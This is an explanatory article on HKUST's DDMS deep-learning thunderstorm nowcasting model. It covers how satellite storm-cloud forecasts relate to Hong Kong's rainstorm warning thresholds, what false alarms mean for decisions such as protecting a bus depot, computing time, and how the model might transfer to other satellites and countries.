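### From storm cloud to a rainstorm warning

The Hong Kong Observatory issues an amber rainstorm warning when more than 30 millimetres of rain has fallen or is likely to fall in an hour, a red warning for more than 50 and a black warning for more than 70. The rain has to be widespread across the city and likely to continue. In 2025 the Observatory issued 16 red and five black warnings, both records, according to its annual report.

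Heavy rain in Hong Kong can be very local. Before dawn on 27 August 2026, more than 70 millimetres fell in an hour in the Islands district, in the city's southwest, which is rain at the black level. Only the amber signal, the lowest, was in force, and the Observatory said that a red one would depend on how the storms developed, METROHK reported. A forecast of storm cloud over southern Guangdong could have been right that morning without helping anyone choose between the signals. HKUST's headline result is for 48-kilometre blocks, each larger than Hong Kong's land area.

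Forecasting echoes instead of cloud brings the problem closer to rain but doesn't solve it. A common formula links the echo strength to the rain rate R in millimetres an hour:

dBZ = 10 log₁₀(200 R^1.6)

The table applies it to the three signals, treating the rain as steady for the hour.

| Signal | Rain in an hour | Echo strength | Rain estimated if the echo is 5 dBZ too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
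| Amber | 30 mm | 46.6 dBZ | 15 mm |
| Red | 50 mm | 50.2 dBZ | 24 mm |
| Black | 70 mm | 52.5 dBZ | 34 mm |

The thresholds for the lowest and highest signals are only about 6 dBZ apart. A forecast that is 5 dBZ too low would show black-level rain as barely heavy enough for amber, though the error would hardly be visible on a colour map of the storm.

Cloud tops relate much less directly to these thresholds. Lee and colleagues write that convective clouds differ significantly from the rain on the ground in location, intensity and timing. They conclude that there is "still a long way to go" before AI models trained on cloud-top data can provide early warnings of severe convective weather. They published this in March, while the Observatory was testing DDMS and two months after HKUST said the system could predict Black Rainstorms up to four hours ahead.

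Lee and colleagues don't name DDMS, but their description fits it. The Observatory has its own satellite models, so it isn't a neutral judge. But the physics supports the Observatory's view on this point, as does Su's own remark that DDMS can't forecast rainfall amounts.

Chen Fei, a meteorologist at HKUST, told Wu that a heavy-rain warning should also include the likely effects and the places that people in low-lying areas should avoid. This requires information about drains, slopes and traffic that satellite images don't contain.

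### When a forecast with many false alarms is worth acting on

A forecast that is wrong most of the time can still save money if acting on it costs much less than the damage it could prevent. Suppose a bus depot floods in extreme rain. Moving the buses to higher ground costs HK$20,000 and prevents HK$200,000 of damage if the flood comes. The move takes three hours, so a radar forecast that covers only the next hour or two would come too late.

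If p is the chance of a flood when the alarm sounds, moving the buses pays when

p × 200,000 > 20,000

or when p is above 0.1. Take a forecast with 80 false alarms in every 100. The depot spends HK$2 million on 100 moves and prevents HK$4 million of damage in the 20 real floods, so it comes out HK$2 million ahead. It would break even at 90 false alarms in 100.

The depot can't use the false alarm ratio from the DDMS test on its own, because it measures errors in forecasting cloud rather than floods. In June 2022, about 60% of the storm cloud that DDMS forecast appeared in the right pixel. If a tenth of that cloud brought enough rain to flood the depot, the chance of a flood after each alarm would be 6%. The depot would then spend HK$2 million responding to 100 alarms to prevent HK$1.2 million of damage, so it would do better to ignore them.

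The result changes if the depot can take a cheaper first step. If calling in extra drivers costs HK$2,000 and lets the depot clear the buses within an hour, it could call them in on each DDMS alarm and wait for radar before moving any buses. If radar then justified a move in 15 of the 100 cases, including all six floods, the depot would spend HK$500,000 in total and prevent the same HK$1.2 million of damage. This is a good reason to combine satellite and radar forecasts, as HKUST and the Observatory plan to do.

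Other users have different thresholds. Closing every school in a city is expensive, so an education department would need a much higher chance of dangerous rain before acting. A company that only has to message its drivers could act on a much lower chance. This may explain some of the commercial interest in DDMS. A start-up from HKUST is selling custom versions, and insurers, power stations and a Vietnamese ride-hailing firm have expressed interest, according to Wu.

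The arithmetic leaves out missed storms and the effect of false alarms on people, who may stop responding after repeated wasted moves. DDMS missed about half of the storm cloud in June 2022, so a clear map does not guarantee dry weather at the depot.

### Running time

DDMS takes eight minutes to produce all 16 maps over the full 20 million square kilometres, according to an early version of *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using deep diffusion models of satellite*. A new image arrives every 15 minutes, so this is fast enough for a weather service to finish each forecast before the next image comes in. The delay uses up more than half the lead time of the first map, but only about 3% of the last map's four hours.

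An ensemble would be harder to run in time. Ten forecasts run one after another would take up to 80 minutes, and by the end the satellite would have sent five newer images. A service could avoid this delay by running the forecasts at the same time on ten sets of hardware. The team wants to make the model more efficient and build physical laws into it, according to Meteorological Technology International.

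Su told Wu that the team might also shrink the model's smallest scale from 4 kilometres to 100 metres or less. The same area contains 1,600 times as many pixels at 100 metres as at 4 kilometres. If the running time grew in proportion, a four-hour forecast for the whole region would take about nine days. The present system could cover about 9,300 square kilometres at that resolution in eight minutes, enough for Hong Kong and its surroundings.

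But the satellite's infrared band has pixels 4 kilometres wide, and any detail a network adds inside them is invented. Real detail at 100 metres would have to come from other instruments. Su also mentioned adding lightning, wind fields and more examples of extreme weather, which seem more likely to improve rainfall forecasts than smaller pixels.

### Other satellites and countries

The preprint calls DDMS "highly transferable", and HKUST says the algorithm can be applied to data from different satellites. But the preprint's tests use only data from FengYun-4A. In January, the team said it still hoped to adapt the model to other satellites, according to The Standard.

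The general method should transfer well to other geostationary satellites, because several have a similar infrared band and a network can learn from any of them. Using the trained network unchanged is riskier. For example, DDMS learned from images 15 minutes apart, but the satellite images that the Observatory uses arrive every 10 minutes. With those images, every cloud would seem to move a third more slowly, and the 16 forecast frames would reach only 2 hours 40 minutes ahead. Small differences in calibration also matter, because an error of a few degrees can add or remove storms on the map.

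Retraining would deal with both problems. The first training run took about 30 days, but starting from the existing network would probably be quicker. To find out how much retraining is needed, the team could run the existing network on a second satellite's images of eastern China and score both sets of forecasts for the same storms.

Places with little or no radar have the most to gain, and they could receive DDMS maps without building anything. China already has ways to deliver such forecasts abroad. In July 2026 the China Meteorological Administration launched the MAZU-FengYun Satellite AI Box, which combines hardware and software to receive and process satellite data for users worldwide, according to WMO's *CMA unveils MAZU-FengYun Satellite AI Box to boost global early warning capabilities* (2026). MAZU is China's AI-based early-warning system, and Global Times reports that Nepal has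 received a customised version. It is unclear whether the Box or Nepal's version includes DDMS or the October convection model.

A satellite forecast is more valuable in a country without radar, but it is also harder to use, because a bus depot there can't wait for radar to confirm the storm, as the depot in the example could. Nepal has a further difficulty because it borders the Tibetan Plateau, where the experts who labelled the training images considered storm identification unreliable. Before basing warnings on DDMS, a weather service there would need to compare at least one rainy season of forecasts with rain gauge readings to learn how often forecast storm cloud brings dangerous rain.
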